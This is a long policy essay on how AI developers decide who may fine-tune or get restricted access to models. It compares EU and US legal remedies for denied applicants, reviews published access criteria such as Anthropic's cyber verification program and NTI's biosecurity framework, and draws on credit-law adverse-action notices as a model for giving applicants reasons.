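The Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150) wouldn't help a company that is denied access to fine-tuning. Article 4 requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts, suspends or ends its service to a business, but the regulation covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as online marketplaces and app stores. A company that fine-tunes a model buys a service for its own use, and the developer doesn't connect it with consumers. Article 4 also applies only to businesses already on a platform, not to those refused admission.

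This regulation may not last long. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Digital Omnibus would repeal provisions of the regulation because newer platform laws have made some older rules obsolete.

The Digital Services Act, one of those newer laws, requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they remove it or suspend an account because of it. It also gives users of online platforms complaint and appeal rights. Because a fine-tuning service stores its customers' training files, a customer whose file the developer blocked could argue for a statement of reasons, but an applicant who never got access has no file to block. The complaint and appeal rights are even less likely to help either of them, because they apply to platforms that distribute content to the public.

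Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has a serious adverse effect on them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, creditworthiness, public benefits and border control, but not access to AI services. It also excludes biometric checks that only confirm people are who they claim to be, such as matching a selfie to a passport.

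The EU has been revising the AI Act separately from the GDPR. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months (SCL, *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026), and member states' representatives confirmed a compromise with Parliament in May 2026 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The start date matters little to a denied applicant, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover the decision to refuse fine-tuning access.

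### Consumer reports in US law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is the US federal law most likely to cover an identity check. It applies to consumer reports, which reporting agencies supply for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and some other transactions the individual starts. These reports contain information about the individual's credit, character, reputation or personal characteristics. If a developer rejected an individual partly because of such a report, it would have to notify them and name the agency. An applicant the agency had confused with a fraudster could then dispute the record, but the developer wouldn't have to explain its decision.

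Most vetting probably falls outside this law. A passport photograph that an applicant sends to the developer doesn't come from a reporting agency, and the developer's own records of a customer's past behavior aren't a consumer report. Vendors of identity checks often state in their contracts that their results are not consumer reports. Whether the law applies depends on what the information is and how the parties use it, not on that label, but because of the label an applicant should expect a dispute over whether the results are covered.

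The law also protects individuals and not companies. It is less clear how it treats an individual who applies for business purposes.

### Automated decisions in Colorado and California

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It will apply to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). When an automated system materially influences an adverse decision about a person, the company using it will have 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The company must also offer human review on request, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the system.

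That would be a decent procedure for a denied fine-tuning applicant, but the law doesn't cover access to fine-tuning. It covers only education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. A freelancer who needs fine-tuning for their work wouldn't qualify under employment, because that category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship.

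Adding AI access to the list would only partly solve this. Colorado separately excludes activities related to cybersecurity and fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification. The wording may exclude only identity checks that another law requires, but a developer would surely argue for the broader reading. Individuals can't sue under the new law, so they would depend on the state's attorney general to contest that reading.

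Even people the law covers may not learn the actual reason for a decision. They can ask for the types, categories and sources of personal data the company used. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on the state's draft rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, points out that a rejected job applicant can do little with the phrase "employment information". If the company says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check its records. Thornhill wants the rules to require reasons this specific, and a fine-tuning applicant would need the same detail.

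California's rules on automated decisions also protect individuals. They cover financial services, housing, education, employment and contracting, and health care, but they too omit access to AI services. For the rules to apply, technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, according to CCIA (2026), a technology industry group that wants Colorado to raise its lower threshold. A developer whose staff genuinely reviewed each application would therefore fall outside California's rules even if the state added AI access to the list.

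### The same denial in Vienna and in Texas

Suppose a freelance programmer in Vienna and a 20-person company in Texas both apply to fine-tune the same frontier model. Both have recently moved, and an identity vendor still has their old addresses. The vendor's automated check gives each a low score, and the AI company's system denies both applications within a minute. No person reviews either application, and both applicants receive the same one-line refusal.

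The freelancer should start by asking the AI company and the vendor for their personal data. Each normally has a month to reply. The replies should show the old address, which the freelancer can have corrected before reapplying. This might solve the problem without anyone having to decide whether Article 22 applies.

If the AI company also denies the corrected application automatically, the freelancer can demand an explanation and a human review under the GDPR. The company's best reply is probably that the denial has no serious effect, because the freelancer can fine-tune an older model or an open one. The Austrian phone customer's case helps the freelancer, since her contract was worth only €10 a month, but the Court of Justice did not examine whether losing it was serious enough. A letter from a client who would hire the freelancer only if they can fine-tune this model would be stronger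 evidence. The freelancer can complain to Austria's data protection authority for free. Even if the complaint succeeds, an employee of the AI company will do the review and may deny the application again.

The Texas company can't use the GDPR. The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover a report about a company's address. The Colorado and California rules protect individuals, and Texas's own privacy law protects people acting in an individual or household context. The company could ask the vendor to update its record if it knew that the vendor existed and that the address was the problem, but no one has to tell it either fact.

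Moving the company to Vienna would hardly help, because the GDPR wouldn't protect it there either. A freelancer in Texas would have slightly more protection than the company, but only if the vendor's check counted as a consumer report and the law covered the freelancer's application.

The denied company would have slightly more recourse if the developer had published its access criteria. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a developer that advertised one set of conditions and applied another could face a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission wouldn't have to act on the complaint, and the criteria would need to be specific enough for someone to show that the developer hadn't followed them.

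## Publishing the criteria for access

A developer that promises to publish its access criteria could mean the rules on who may apply, the evidence it accepts, the factors it weighs, the thresholds it sets, or the signals it treats as suspicious. Honest applicants need some of these much more than others.

### Five kinds of criteria

If a developer publishes who may apply, a four-person company that wants to fine-tune a frontier model on insurance claims can check whether it is eligible before applying. Anthropic publishes such rules for its cyber program, where individuals can apply only for Defense Access and nobody on the free plan can apply. But an eligible company can't tell from these rules how likely it is to be accepted.

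A list of accepted evidence is probably more useful to an honest company than anything else a developer could publish. The company is what it claims to be, but it has to prove it. Once it knows that the developer wants a registration number and a client reference, it can get them.

Knowing which factors a reviewer weighs, such as security, purpose and track record, helps applicants decide what to write about, but they need the thresholds to know how much is enough. If the developer requires businesses to have been registered for at least a year, a company registered ten months ago can wait two months instead of applying and being denied without knowing why.

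Some programs have no fixed threshold to publish. In its AI for Science program, which awards usage credits, Anthropic scores the applications, assesses them for biosecurity concerns and gives credits to the highest-scoring ones, so the passing score depends on who else applies. The same would be true for a developer with room for only fifty fine-tuning customers. It should at least announce that places are limited, because a company rejected in favor of stronger applicants may have nothing to fix in its application.

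Suspicious signals might include several applications from one device, or a business address that belongs to a mail-forwarding service. Most honest applicants never trigger one, so publishing the list would mainly help the few who do. It would help them a lot, since they may have met every stated condition and have no idea why they failed. Malicious applicants would also like to see the list.

### What academic programs publish

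Developers seem to publish eligibility conditions much more readily than details of later steps. Of the ten programs offering academics accounts, credits or computing time that Lavinda examined in September 2026, nine stated eligibility conditions. But six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used it or achieved anything with it. In eight or nine programs, the terms left it unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further action by a university.

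The range is "eight or nine" because Lavinda had AI models code the documents in two passes. Both passes found nine programs with eligibility conditions, but one counted 54 conditions and the other 37, largely because they treated multi-part application forms differently. Applicants face a similar difficulty, since a form rarely distinguishes questions that can lead to a denial from those that only collect information.

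The figure of nine out of ten probably makes the field look better than it is, because Lavinda included only programs whose terms anyone could read without logging in, signing a nondisclosure agreement or contacting a sales team. Microsoft's invitation-only fine-tuning of GPT-5 might not have qualified. The study also recorded ten features of each program, but not whether applicants could get reasons for a denial or appeal it.

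### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which a reviewer can apply with little judgment, and standards, which require much more. "Registered for at least one year" is a rule. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, which gives vetted institutions models with fewer restrictions on biology, uses a standard. OpenAI considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety, security and the intended use. The program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, and they must ask their account representative for an application.

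Rules and standards both lead to false denials and false approvals, but in different ways. A rule that applicants must have operated for at least a year turns away a ten-month-old company whose founders have worked in the field for twenty years, and it doesn't exclude a three-year-old company that has never had a customer. Every reviewer who applies the rule makes the same mistakes, so outsiders can point them out and the developer can fix them by rewriting the rule.

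Under a standard, a sensible reviewer would admit the new company and ask the old one some questions. A tired or prejudiced reviewer might do neither. One reviewer may require a biosafety committee as part of good "governance", while another accepts a written policy. Outsiders can't see this inconsistency, and the developer will notice it only if it compares decisions. A denied laboratory would also struggle to show that a reviewer had misapplied such a loose standard.

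Workload also matters, because a developer does most of the work on a rule when writing it but has to apply a standard afresh to every application. Rules are probably the only practical choice for thousands of routine fine-tuning requests, but a few dozen requests to train the most dangerous capabilities justify careful individual judgment.

A developer can also combine fixed rules with case-by-case judgment. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that companies hosting biological AI tools automatically refuse anyone on certain US government lists, such as sanctions and export restriction lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Research institutions would use their own judgment about everyone else. Applicants can look themselves up on the public lists, so this part of the decision should rarely surprise them.

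A developer could also use rules to grant access. Anyone who supplied the listed proof would get access unless a reviewer found a specific problem, and anyone who couldn't would get an individual review. Ordinary applicants would be nearly certain of the outcome, and reviewers could spend their time on unusual cases. Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access come fairly close to this.

### Anthropic's evidence list

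Red Team Access covers up to 75 people in an organization and lets them develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so a testing firm that doesn't qualify can't use them for much of its work.

Every applicant must attest to six security controls: phishing-resistant logins, access keys replaced at least every seven days, accounts on the company's own domain, devices the organization controls, controls on outbound network traffic, and background checks. The applicant then finds the description that fits it and gathers the matching evidence.

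| Applicant | Evidence that Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| Company testing its own systems | Proof of a security program, such as an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report or a paid bug bounty that has run for 12 months; the testing team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test; and one sign of skill, such as certified testers or a redacted test report |
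| Security testing firm | One of: authority to assign entries in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams; a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw; or an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of: business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
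| Government testing team | The same as for a company testing its own systems, without the proof of a security program |

The smaller firm has to send more documents, but it doesn't need an accreditation. An 18-month-old firm with two certified testers and one recent client reference has everything on the list. A firm with only one certified tester can't take this route. It could still qualify as an ordinary testing firm if it recently found a flaw and a CVE record credits it by name, which takes skill more than money.

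Anthropic also explains what evidence it accepts. It prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, but takes a full, dated document if no link exists. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These details probably prevent more false denials than any statement of principle, because an honest firm could otherwise easily send a screenshot of a valid certificate.

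The main gap is the lack of explanation for the sentence "Matching a row doesn't guarantee approval." A firm that matches a row and is still turned down can't tell whether the reviewer didn't accept its proof or something outside the evidence list decided the matter. The general grounds that Anthropic used to publish filled part of this gap. Anthropic could be much clearer and still keep its discretion by listing the kinds of problem that can defeat an otherwise complete application.

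Approval for Red Team Access also covers only work on the organization's own systems. A firm that tests clients' systems therefore needs a further approval for each service it offers them. Anthropic sensibly explains this in advance, so firms don't first learn of it after passing the review. It has also given notice that Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins from December 15, 2026, so applicants and existing users can prepare, which they couldn't do if the criteria were secret.

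A developer could reuse some of this list for fine-tuning almost unchanged. A SOC 2 report, for example, is as relevant to a company uploading patient records as to one testing networks. The evidence of skill would have to change, because security testing has its own exams, accreditors and public record of discoveries, while people in every trade use fine-tuning and it has no comparable profession. A developer would have to look for evidence from the applicant's own field, and might accept a hospital's license, a university's ethics approval or the claims company's contract with an insurer. Many applicants wouldn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so the fallback route would matter even more than in Anthropic's program.

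### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

The January 2026 framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, is designed for biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. The framework sorts these tools into four risk levels and sets checks on users according to the risk level and the form of access. People who use a tool on the developer's servers generally face lighter checks than those who download the model, because the developer can monitor their use.

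| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy that can evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
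| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To confirm that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user, the developer automatically checks an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools. To confirm a reason for access, it checks the person's identity more thoroughly, perhaps with a video call or a government ID, and looks for a link to science, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. To confirm a specific project, it might look at grant documents or call a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those at companies that make DNA to order, which often ask for a biosafety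 officer's signature before they fill a risky order.

Hosted fine-tuning fits awkwardly into this table. The developer keeps the model's weights, which suggests the lighter checks, but the customer can change how the model behaves, which ordinary users of a hosted tool can't. NTI notes that some hosted tools allow fine-tuning and recommends safeguards and monitoring for it, but doesn't give it its own column. A cautious developer might apply the download checks to anyone who wants to fine-tune a tool at level 3 or 4.

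NTI first held six case-study interviews with developers and funders who had set up or considered such controls. It then interviewed 15 more people and circulated a draft before an online workshop in September 2025. Interviews and a workshop were a good way to find out which checks are practical, but they couldn't measure how many legitimate users the checks would turn away or how many malicious ones they would stop. The framework includes no error rates.

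NTI calls for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria", but it doesn't want its own checks treated as fixed requirements, and it accepts that decisions will ultimately rest on reviewers' good-faith judgment. For example, a reviewer can accept a "reasonable explanation" of an applicant's affiliation. That helps legitimate users with unusual backgrounds, but two reviewers could easily disagree about what is reasonable. To be both flexible and consistent, a developer would have to record which explanations it accepted and consult them in similar cases.

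### Who can meet the criteria

All these criteria are easier to meet for institutions that already have the paperwork. A SOC 2 report requires an outside auditor, and applicants without an institution can't supply an institutional email address. NTI acknowledges that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, a loose term for lower-income countries.

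Some applicants also have to reapply to keep their access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists the access programs that a group of African projects used, based on public documents from December 2025. These programs offer research access and computing resources, not necessarily fine-tuning. None provided long-term access that renewed automatically. Anthropic required researchers to reapply, and OpenAI left reapplication to its discretion. A laboratory that struggles to document its legitimacy may therefore have to do it again for its next project.

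This is a serious objection to many criteria, but only partly an objection to publishing them. If a developer secretly prefers famous universities, a laboratory in Nairobi is just as disadvantaged and has no published criterion to challenge. Informal systems can be even narrower. One foundation that NTI interviewed shares biological datasets mainly with people it already knows, and so has felt no need for formal checks. Publication may make the bias more rigid, though, because a reviewer with an official list of certificates has an excuse not to consider anything else.

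One remedy is to accept other evidence of the same fact. Anthropic does this in its route for smaller firms, and NTI suggests that a reviewer who doesn't recognize an institution should look at its website or other public sources. The substitute has to be something the excluded applicants can get. Two testers with international certifications may be a modest requirement in London but a large expense in a country where salaries are much lower, and a client reference would be cheaper.

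Another is human review. One of NTI's interviewees wanted a person, not automated checks, to evaluate what applicants submit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a joint testing exercise by national AI safety institutes that gives this some indirect support. Automated scorers disagreed with humans between 15 and 41 percent of the time, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories they disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The scorers were judging AI safety tests, not applications, but a developer should be wary of letting a similar system assess a reference letter in Kiswahili.

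But people have biases too. In a field experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, researchers received emails asking for paywalled articles or unpublished datasets. Signals of the sender's race affected responses to requests for articles, while the sender's institution mattered more for datasets. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) simulated the experiment with five language models playing a professor. When the models could grant only one of two requests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored people from the Global South, while two small open models favored those from the Global North. When requests arrived one at a time, all five models approved every request.

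An applicant's country could therefore help or hurt their chances depending on which model a developer used, at least when places are scarce. Neither outcome is defensible in a vetting process. Automated reviewers are easier to test, however, because a developer can rerun the same application with a different country on it. The developer could test human reviewers the same way, though less often, to learn whether human review was helping the applicants it was meant to help.

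Institutions could also vouch for applicants. Feldman and colleagues propose that researchers apply for biological AI tools through their own institution, which would check them and accept responsibility for them. The tool's host would keep a list of trusted institutions. Those institutions could also sponsor outsiders, including independent researchers, but would risk their own standing if the person misused the tool. An applicant with no certificates or track record could then rely on a sponsor in place of much of the paperwork.

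This partly moves the bias from the applicant to the institution. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a host might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, or an existing relationship with the host. A good university in a poorer country may have only the committee. They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which seems harsh, since an institution may refuse just because sponsorship is extra work with no reward. When the paper came out, Lavinda's university still hadn't replied to a request to use an AI workspace, even though that request didn't require it to vouch for a stranger.

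Vouching could also leave an applicant with nobody to complain to. If a university declines to forward an application, the developer hasn't denied anything, so its promises to give reasons or hear appeals wouldn't apply. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals, review times and the criteria for trusting institutions to whoever adopts the framework. A host that adopted it would need to require its trusted institutions to give reasons too. Many fine-tuning customers are small businesses with no parent institution, so they would need another sponsor, perhaps a trade association.

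The case for an outside accreditor is strongest when an applicant competes with the developer. Anthropic, for example, has set up a biology laboratory and is expanding a drug program, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). A drug company that wanted access to Anthropic's restricted biology capabilities might have to describe its research plans to a potential rival, which would judge whether they were legitimate. Even a fair denial would look suspicious. An accreditor could examine the plans in confidence and tell the developer only that the company had passed.

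Toh and Jain recommend that an independent standards body publish the criteria, evidence and access conditions for each tier of AI system, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. Their proposal mainly covers classifying systems, so someone would still have to create a process for examining applicants. Security testing already has such a process, and Anthropic accepts accreditations from bodies such as CREST. But accreditation does little for an applicant that competes with the developer if the developer can still reject it without explanation. Accreditors also charge fees, which small firms and laboratories in poorer countries are least able to pay, so developers that rely on accreditation should probably cover some of the cost.

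## Giving reasons: adverse-action notices in credit law

A denied applicant can read the published criteria and still not know which one it failed. American lenders have had to explain their denials since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 so that people whom a lender turned down could find out why. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected reasons to expose discrimination, teach applicants how lenders judged them and give them a chance to correct mistakes. Lenders give these reasons in a letter called an adverse-action notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires them to disclose where damaging information came from.

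### What a lender must tell the applicant

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. A denial must include either the specific reasons or a notice that the applicant may ask for them. An applicant who receives only the notice has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The reasons can therefore arrive up to four months after the application is complete.

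A lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B explicitly rules out saying only that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant's score was too low. OpenAI's phrase for failed verifications, that an organization "does not meet current eligibility requirements", would almost certainly be unlawful as the only reason for refusing a loan. So would "You are not an eligible customer", from Microsoft's list for its government cloud.

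The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, addresses many of the practical questions a developer would face. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic denial, the lender has to name it. If an applicant passes an automated score but fails a human review, the reasons must come from the human review, and vice versa. A developer that checks identity by machine and purpose by hand could follow the same rule, so that applicants would know which check they failed.

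Under the commentary, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short or explaining why the factor counts.

If a lender has enough information to decide on an incomplete application, it can't give incompleteness as the reason for a denial. If it needs more information, it may either deny the application as incomplete or send the applicant a written list of what is missing, with a reasonable deadline for supplying it.

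Two further provisions cover situations that closely resemble AI access. A customer who asks a lender whether they would qualify has not applied for credit, but Regulation B treats the inquiry as a denied application if the lender evaluates the customer's information and tells them no. A developer that invites customers to fine-tune could adopt the same test, which would help companies that ask and are refused. A lender that offers a smaller loan than the applicant wanted must also send a notice if the applicant doesn't accept the offer within 90 days. Anthropic's practice of giving some cyber applicants a lower tier is a kind of counteroffer, and those who wanted the higher tier could reasonably expect reasons too.

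Unlike the GDPR, Regulation B also covers companies. A business with revenue of $1 million or less in the previous year has nearly the same rights as a consumer, although the lender may announce the decision orally and may explain the right to reasons when the business applies. A larger business is entitled to a decision within a reasonable time, but to written reasons only if it asks in writing within 60 days, presumably because larger firms know how to ask. For fine-tuning, where most applicants are probably companies, the rule for larger businesses may be the better model, since the developer would have to write explanations only for applicants who request them.

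The requirements are also lighter for very small lenders, which may give their notices, including the reasons, orally if they received no more than 150 applications in the previous year. A developer with a few dozen fine-tuning applicants could therefore meet the requirements for a small lender by phoning each applicant it denies.

### Where the information came from

A lender can accurately state why it denied credit even when the record it relied on is wrong. Section 615 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act addresses this problem when a lender relies even partly on a consumer report. According to PolicyRisk's *§1681m Requirements on Users of Consumer Reports*, the lender must give the name and contact details of the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. It must also tell the applicant that the agency didn't make the decision, and that the applicant can dispute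 errors and can get a free copy of the report within 60 days. The agency then usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or can't be verified.

These duties apply in addition to Regulation B. A lender can't satisfy both laws just by writing that it looked at a credit report. If it refused the loan because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice has to mention the debts.

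A borrower's rights over the same fact can depend on how the lender obtained it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes for rental history. If a reporting agency supplied the history, the borrower gets the agency's name, a free copy and a dispute process. If the lender phoned the landlord, the borrower can only ask what kind of information the landlord gave. If the lender found late rent in bank statements that the borrower sent in, section 615 gives the borrower no rights, and they have to rely on the reasons given under Regulation B. A developer designing its own notices could skip these distinctions and name any outside source it relied on.

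The case of Sergio Ramirez shows why the source matters. In 2011 a car dealership refused to sell him a car because a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. The salesman mentioned the list, so Ramirez knew what to complain about, and TransUnion eventually removed the alert. When the resulting lawsuit reached the Supreme Court in 2021, the class included 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent 1,853 of those files to businesses.

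Feldman and colleagues propose automatically refusing people on government lists, which carries the same risk. An honest applicant with a common name may be refused by mistake, and will need to be told that a list was the reason.

### How a lender picks reasons from a score

A traditional scoring model adds up the points an applicant gets for each factor. If a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 160, every factor contributed something to that score, so the lender needs a way to decide which ones caused the denial. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The lender can use the average among applicants who barely passed or the average among all applicants. Other methods that give similar results are also acceptable.

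The numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Card balances | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 25 | none | 28 | none |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 22 | none | 24 | none |
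| Total | 160 | 202 | | 242 | |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces card balances and length of credit history, while the second produces payment history and card balances. Both notices are lawful, even though the applicant, the model and the decision are the same. The first method leaves out payment history because people who barely pass tend to have mediocre payment histories too, so this applicant doesn't look much worse by comparison.

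Machine-learning models make the choice harder because a factor's effect may depend on the others. Card balances might matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one, so the lender has no single column of points to compare. Lenders often estimate each factor's contribution with a technique based on Shapley values, which averages the factor's effect over many combinations of the other factors. The estimate still depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

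These models may be worth using despite their drawbacks. FinRegLab (2026), a research group that studies financial technology, lists more accurate risk assessment among their benefits, with fewer mistaken denials and fewer bad loans. An applicant would presumably rather be correctly approved than wrongly denied with a good explanation. But a lender that uses such a model still owes the people it turns down an accurate explanation.

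A developer may need to calculate its reasons for a denial if it or its vendor combines many weak signals into a single risk rating. But a reviewer who refuses a company because its contractors use unmanaged laptops already has a reason. Regulation B also covers credit decisions based on this kind of judgment, and requires the stated reasons to be factors the person actually reviewed.

### Whether a reason tells the applicant what to change

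The applicant in the table might read "card balances" and pay off every card. If the model gives at most 60 points for card balances, the new total is 195 and the lender denies the application again. The original reason was accurate but didn't cover everything the applicant needed to change to be approved.

A principal reason identifies a factor that counted against the applicant, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have qualified with $5,000 more income". In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that both depend on assumptions that often fail. The factors in a model don't map neatly onto things people can do, and changing one may change another. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job raises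 their income but resets their length of time in the job. The lender may also have updated its model by the time the applicant returns.

Barocas and colleagues also worry about who chooses which factors to highlight. A lender that can highlight only a few has some power to steer applicants, and it doesn't know which changes are easy for a particular person. To give useful advice, it would have to learn much more about that person's life, which many applicants wouldn't welcome.

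Defenders of reasons can accept most of this, because advice was only one of several purposes of the 1976 amendment. A notice that cites unpaid debts is very useful to someone who has none, even if it would give poor guidance to someone who has many. Notices can also help reveal discrimination when a lender gives one applicant a reason that it overlooks in others. When Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, they similarly argued that these could help people understand and contest a decision as well as change the next one. Researchers have since built methods that search only for changes a person could plausibly make, which rules out suggestions such as becoming younger.

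Both sides seem right about different applicants. Reasons are more useful for catching errors than for planning improvements. Advice may be easier to give for fine-tuning than for credit, because many access criteria are separate requirements rather than points in a total. A company that lacks phishing-resistant logins can add them and know that it has met that condition. The criticism applies fully to a broad standard such as OpenAI's "governance and safety indicators" for biology access, where even the reviewer may not know how much improvement would be enough.

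### Mistakes that people find when they look

The best evidence on errors comes from a credit report study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to Congress in December 2012. The researchers recruited 1,001 consumers, chosen at random so that their credit scores resembled the population's. Each participant reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with a trained assistant, 2,968 reports in all. Those who found a potentially important error disputed it through the ordinary legal process. The company behind the FICO credit score then recalculated their scores.

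| Result | Participants | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, which could mean cheaper loans | 52 | 5.2% |

About four in five of those who found an error got at least one report changed, so most of these complaints were not frivolous. But only one in five of them moved to a better tier. For most, the errors made no practical difference, but for about one in twenty people overall, they could have cost money.

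A right to dispute corrects many mistakes, but people don't always pursue it until they are satisfied. In 2015, the FTC reported on a follow-up with 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus had not fully resolved in their favor. Of these, 84 still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of the 84 planned to give up.

Newer surveys find more errors but are weaker evidence. Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their credit reports in 2021, and 34 percent found at least one mistake. In a similar exercise with more than 4,000 volunteers in 2024, 44 percent did. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and these surveys count even a wrong middle initial as a mistake. The FTC study is still valuable despite its age because it tested whether reported errors were confirmed when disputed, which neither survey did.

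The FTC's participants, however, were not responding to a recent credit denial, and they had an assistant to help them. The study shows that people find mistakes when they can see their records and challenge them. It can't show how many denied applicants read the notice, request the report and find an error, but the share is probably much lower than among the study's participants.

Lenders also use newer kinds of data that the study didn't cover. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes AI models that use alternative data to judge people with short credit histories. It treats the ability to challenge a rejection as crucial because such models may err. A vendor's file on a small biotechnology company is perhaps closer to such data than to a credit report that three large bureaus have maintained for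 decades. The file's error rate is unknown and will probably stay unknown without notices.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The wording of the duty to give reasons has barely changed in recent years, but regulators have issued and withdrawn guidance on how it applies to AI. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest item from its sample forms when that item didn't reflect the actual reason, and called for more detail when an applicant wouldn't expect the reason, such as the kind of shops they used.

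On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 documents that day, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that multiple items concerned AI and adverse-action notices. The agency left open the possibility of reissuing some of them.

The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so withdrawing them did not abolish the duty to give reasons. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, told Democrats on a House committee in August that the act already requires specific, accurate reasons and that regulators should reject complexity as an excuse. The text of Regulation B supports this reading, since it has no exception for complicated models. The withdrawal did deprive lenders of the CFPB's explanation of how to comply, and applicants of a clear signal that the agency would insist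 on compliance. The CFPB has also cut back its fair-lending rules, and Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that it then withdrew a 2020 advisory on lending programs for underserved communities. Those changes concern discrimination and special programs more than notices.

On April 17, 2026, three bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. They also rescinded the 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, called novel and rapidly evolving. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the omission, arguing that no fixed framework could keep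 up. By June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were still pressing banks about AI in lending, according to Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*.

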